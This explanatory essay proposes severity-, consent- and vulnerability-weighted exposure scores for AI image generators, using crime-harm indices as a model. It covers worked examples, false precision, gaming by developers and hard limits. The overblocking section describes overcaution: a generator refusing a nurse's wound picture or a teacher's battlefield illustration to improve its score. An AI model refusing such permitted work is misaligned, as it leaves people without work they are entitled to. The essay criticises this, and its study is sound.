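*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, from the University of Cambridge, weights each offence by the starting point in official sentencing guidelines, which is 15 years, or 5,475 days, for homicide. For lesser offences, it uses the hours of work needed to complete a community sentence or pay off a fine. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) instead bases its Crime Severity Score on the sentences courts actually pass. Both measures have lasted, and ONS's *Crime Severity Score* (2025) gives figures for the year to March 2025.

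Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, set early versions of the two side by side. Some of the weights, in days, were:

| Offence | Cambridge | ONS |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and voyeurism | 10 | 41 |
| Assault with injury | 19 | 184 |
| Obscene publications | 91 | 155 |
| Rape of a woman or girl aged 16 or over | 1,825 | 2,895 |

An obscene publications offence counts for about nine times as much as exposure or voyeurism in the Cambridge index, but less than four times as much in the ONS index. Rape makes up 36% of all crime harm on the Cambridge weights and 20% on the ONS weights.

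The differences arise partly because real sentences reflect the offender's past. The first person jailed for cyberflashing in England got 66 weeks (462 days) for sending pictures to a woman and a 15-year-old girl, according to Bolt Burdon Kemp's *First jail sentence for cyberflashing in England*. But part of that sentence was for breaching a community order from an earlier sexual offence, so an index that counted all 462 days would overstate the harm of cyberflashing. The Cambridge index avoids this by using the sentencing starting point for someone with no previous convictions.

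Criminal sentences are the least useful of the three sources of weights for scoring unsought images. ONS acknowledges that sentencing data may not capture the full impact of a crime on people. Sentences also depend on how blameworthy the offender was, which has little relevance when a generator makes a mistake, and none of the offence categories that Ashby compares is for showing someone a gory picture. Still, anyone can look sentences up, and they come from public institutions instead of an AI company.

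Health burden is in principle the best basis for severity weights because it can include both how bad a reaction is and how long it lasts. Until researchers have measured those reactions, ratings of how upsetting people find particular images are probably the most practical starting point, as long as evaluators treat the results as rough estimates.

### The formula

Once an evaluator has weights, a simple exposure score is:

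*H* = Σ *nᵢ* × *sᵢ* × *cᵢ* × *vᵢ*

The sum runs over types of exposure, such as "gory image, not requested, seen by a minor". For each type *i*:

- *n* is the number of images that people saw per million requests.
- *s* is the severity weight, relative to a reference image. Here an ordinary suggestive image has a weight of 1.
- *c* is the consent weight. It is 1 if the viewer hadn't agreed to see that kind of material and lower if they had.
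- *v* is the vulnerability weight. It is 1 for an ordinary adult and higher for people whom the same image would harm more.

Multiplying the weights assumes that each one changes the harm by the same proportion regardless of the others. If the weight for minors is 3, a suggestive image and a picture of a corpse must each be three times as bad for a child as for an adult. This is unlikely to be exactly true. Whether the viewer asked for the image probably matters more for a nude than for a mutilated body, which most people would find horrible either way.

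Evaluators could set a separate weight for every combination of severity, consent and vulnerability instead of multiplying a weight for each factor. With four levels of severity, three of consent and three of vulnerability, that would take 36 weights, while multiplying takes ten. There is little evidence for setting even ten, so multiplying is a reasonable simplification, but evaluators should make exceptions where they have good reason to think it fails.

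Other AI benchmarks also multiply their terms. *SciHazard* (2026) scores how dangerous a model's answer to a scientific question is by multiplying the severity of the question, a term for refusal, and a term for how usable and new the information is. If the model refuses, the refusal term is 0, which makes the whole score 0. This makes sense because the user learns nothing dangerous. Giving requested images a consent weight of 0 would be harder to defend, because someone can have nightmares about a picture they asked for.

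The formula also adds up exposures, so, like a violation rate, it doesn't show whether the same person was exposed repeatedly. An evaluator with data on individual users could report repeated exposure separately.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator compares two image generators and finds these unrequested images per million requests:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive images | 1,000 | 300 |
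| Gory images | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 1,005 | 340 |

On a plain count, A is about three times as bad as B. Now give each suggestive image a weight of 1 and each gory image a weight of *w*:

A = 1,000 + 5*w*

B = 300 + 40*w*

B has the higher score, and is therefore worse, when 35*w* is more than 700, or *w* is above 20. An evaluator can compare the systems without knowing the exact weight by deciding whether one gory image is worse than 20 suggestive ones.

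The sources don't settle this. In the American ratings collected by Jiang and colleagues, even the worst and mildest of the 66 kinds of post differ by a factor of less than 15, which would make A worse. The health calculation above gave ratios from 5 to 36. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, counts a severe harm as 24 times a mild one, while *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a ratio of only 4. Those two papers concern quite different harms, but they show that reasonable researchers can choose ratios on either side of 20.

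The best way to compare the severity of gory and suggestive images would be to ask people. Researchers could describe both kinds to consenting adults and have them choose between seeing one gory image and seeing five, 20 or 100 suggestive ones. These choices would show people's preferences, which might differ from how the images affected them.

Consent can shift the result a good deal. Suppose A also produces 2,000 suggestive images per million requests for people who asked for them, and the evaluator counts these at half weight. They add 1,000 to A's score:

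A = 2,000 + 5*w*

B is now worse only when *w* is above about 49. If requested images counted as 0, the threshold would stay at 20. If they counted as 0.94, roughly the ratio between chosen and imposed pictures in the Swiss choice experiments, the threshold would be about 74.

This is a good reason to leave requested images out of the main score. A may produce more of them only because more artists use it, and that shouldn't affect the score for its unrequested images. The evaluator could still report severe reactions to requested images separately.

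Now return to the unrequested images alone and suppose that each exposure counts three times if the viewer is a minor. If 10% of the viewers of both systems' images are minors, both scores rise by 20% and the threshold stays at 20. The weight matters only if the shares differ. With 10% minors for A and 30% for B, and the same mix of images for minors and adults, the scores are:

A = 1.2 × (1,000 + 5*w*) = 1,200 + 6*w*

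B = 1.6 × (300 + 40*w*) = 480 + 64*w*

B is then worse when *w* is above about 12. So an evaluator who thought a gory image was 15 times as bad as a suggestive one would prefer B if both had the same share of minors, but A if B had three times A's share.

The counts are uncertain too. If the evaluator had tested a million requests on each system, chance alone could move the original threshold of 20 to between about 15 and 32. Most of this uncertainty comes from the gory images because there are so few of them. A larger test would narrow the range even if people still disagreed about the weight.

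### False precision

The digits in a score of 1,127.5 mean very little if someone guessed the weights. Even large, careful studies produce unstable weights. A Dutch study's weights fell outside a European study's uncertainty ranges for 54% of the conditions both covered. When Haagsma and Charalampous repeated a question later in the survey, people gave the same answer only about 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

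Some weights are hard to believe. The Dutch study rates severe dementia as slightly less bad than moderate dementia. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, point out that a Chinese study's weights imply that complete hearing loss is better than severe hearing loss.

The order of the conditions is much more reliable than their exact weights. The Dutch and European weights had a rank correlation of 0.94, so the two studies mostly agreed about which conditions were worse. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses this kind of agreement to build a measure of AI risk from the order of severity alone. An evaluator of images can similarly count the images at or above each level of severity. A system with fewer at every level is better whatever the weights are.

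In the example, B has fewer images in total but more gory ones, so ordering the images by severity isn't enough and the evaluator needs at least a rough weight. *First, do NOHARM* uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 because they kept the ranking of AI models stable. Small changes in the weights are therefore unlikely to change the ranking, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. For images, it would be better to publish the threshold and let readers apply their own weights.

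The objection also applies to a plain violation rate, which gives every image a weight of 1. Hardly anyone believes that a suggestive picture is as bad as a picture of a mutilated body, so rough weights, labelled as rough, are better than equal ones. Ashby knew the faults of both crime indices well and still thought either was better than an unweighted count.

### Gaming

If companies compete on a score, some will improve the score without improving the product. Ashby mentions a common view in British policing that numerical targets for offences such as burglary drew attention away from less visible crimes that can do the most harm.

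Weights reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If a gory image counts ten times as much as a suggestive one, removing 100 suggestive images improves B's score as much as removing ten gory ones. If the suggestive images are easier to remove, the developer has an incentive to remove them first.

A developer could also:

- choose the weights after seeing the results;
- label borderline gore as merely suggestive;
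- classify doubtful users as adults;
- add millions of trivial requests to the test, which would lower every rate per million.

Outsiders can make most of this harder by fixing the weights and definitions before the test, writing some of the prompts themselves and checking a sample of the labels. The developer should also publish the counts behind the score, so that anyone who distrusts the weights can recalculate it with different ones.

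ONS reports that better police recording of violent and sexual offences contributed substantially to a rise in recorded crime, and these offences carry heavy weights in the Crime Severity Score. Similarly, an honest AI company that improved its gore detector would find more gore and could look worse than a careless rival. It could guard against this by running the old and new detectors on the same images and publishing both results.

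### Many mild images against a few grave ones

Any weighted sum allows enough mild harms to outweigh a grave one. Crime figures provide an uncomfortable example. The University of Cambridge cites 3,578,000 thefts and 729 homicides in the year to September 2019. Most types of theft have a Cambridge weight of 2 days, so the totals would be roughly:

- thefts: 3,578,000 × 2 ≈ 7.2 million days
- homicides: 729 × 5,475 ≈ 4.0 million days

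Even though each homicide counts for more than 2,700 thefts, theft has the larger weighted total. Some people will accept this, because millions of people lost something. Others will think that no number of stolen bicycles is as bad as a murder, and they may also think that no number of revealing pictures is as bad as one picture that gives someone nightmares for a month.

A moderate response is to report each severity band separately, so that a better result in one doesn't cancel out a worse result in another. A stricter response is to give grave harms absolute priority and consider mild images only to break a tie, but a developer would then have to prefer a million unwanted nudes to a single extra picture of a corpse, which seems wrong too.

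Other fields of AI evaluation have started to measure severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the violations are. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of robots, gives the example of a robot that is allowed to press with at most 200 newtons of force. Presses of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one violation, so the benchmark adds a score for how far the worst violation went over the limit.

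But average severity can mislead on its own. If B stopped showing suggestive images and kept its 40 gory ones, its average severity would rise even though nobody was worse off. Evaluators should publish the number of images in each band along with any average.

### Overblocking of art, news and medicine

A large weight on gore or nudity gives developers a reason to block anything that might qualify. Facebook once removed the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because its rules banned child nudity. A generator with similar rules might refuse a history teacher who wants an illustration of a battlefield or a nurse who needs a picture of an infected wound.

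The formula discourages this to some extent if the main score leaves out images that people asked for. The nurse's picture then adds nothing to the score, however graphic, so the developer gains nothing by refusing her. But filters make mistakes, and a developer might still block every request that mentions wounds to catch a few accidental images. Mishra and colleagues warn that biases in how people use rating scales can also lead developers to train models that refuse harmless requests.

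Evaluators should report the refusal rate for legitimate requests separately from the exposure score. Suppose B cuts its unrequested gory images from 40 to 20 per million by refusing 5,000 medical requests. Its exposure score improves, but many people would think the improvement doesn't justify the refusals, and they need both numbers to judge that.

### Ranges, bands and a hard limit

With these precautions, the evaluator's published comparison might look like this:

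| Per million requests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested suggestive images | 1,000 | 300 |
| Unrequested gory images | 5 | 40 |
| Share of viewers who are minors | 10% | 30% |
| Score if gore counts for 5 | 1,025 | 500 |
| Score if gore counts for 20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Score if gore counts for 50 | 1,250 | 2,300 |

The scores leave out the weight for minors so readers can see its effect separately. Comparisons between systems are valid only within a row, because comparing across rows could weight gore at 5 for one system and 50 for the other. A full report would also include the refusal rates and the uncertainty in each count.

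The worst material should have a hard limit that no score elsewhere can offset. If a generator returned a sexual image of a child to someone who had asked for a picture of a picnic, producing fewer images of revealing swimsuits should not make up for it. *SafeVLA-Bench* has a comparable rule for robots. If a robot collides with itself, it gets the maximum violation score for that run, however well it did otherwise.

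Public ratings partly support this approach. Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed most about the most and least severe content and disagreed most about the middle, which favours firm rules at the top of the scale and ranges below it. But "minor sexualization" was one of the two kinds of post on which countries' rankings differed most, by 45 places out of 66. The case for a hard limit on sexual images of children therefore has to rest mainly on the harm to children, including any real child depicted, rather than on worldwide agreement about severity.

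No developer can prove that a system making billions of images will never cross such a limit, so the limit should include a procedure for confirmed cases. Before release, the developer would have to find the cause, fix it and repeat the test. After release, the developer could switch off the affected feature while doing the same.
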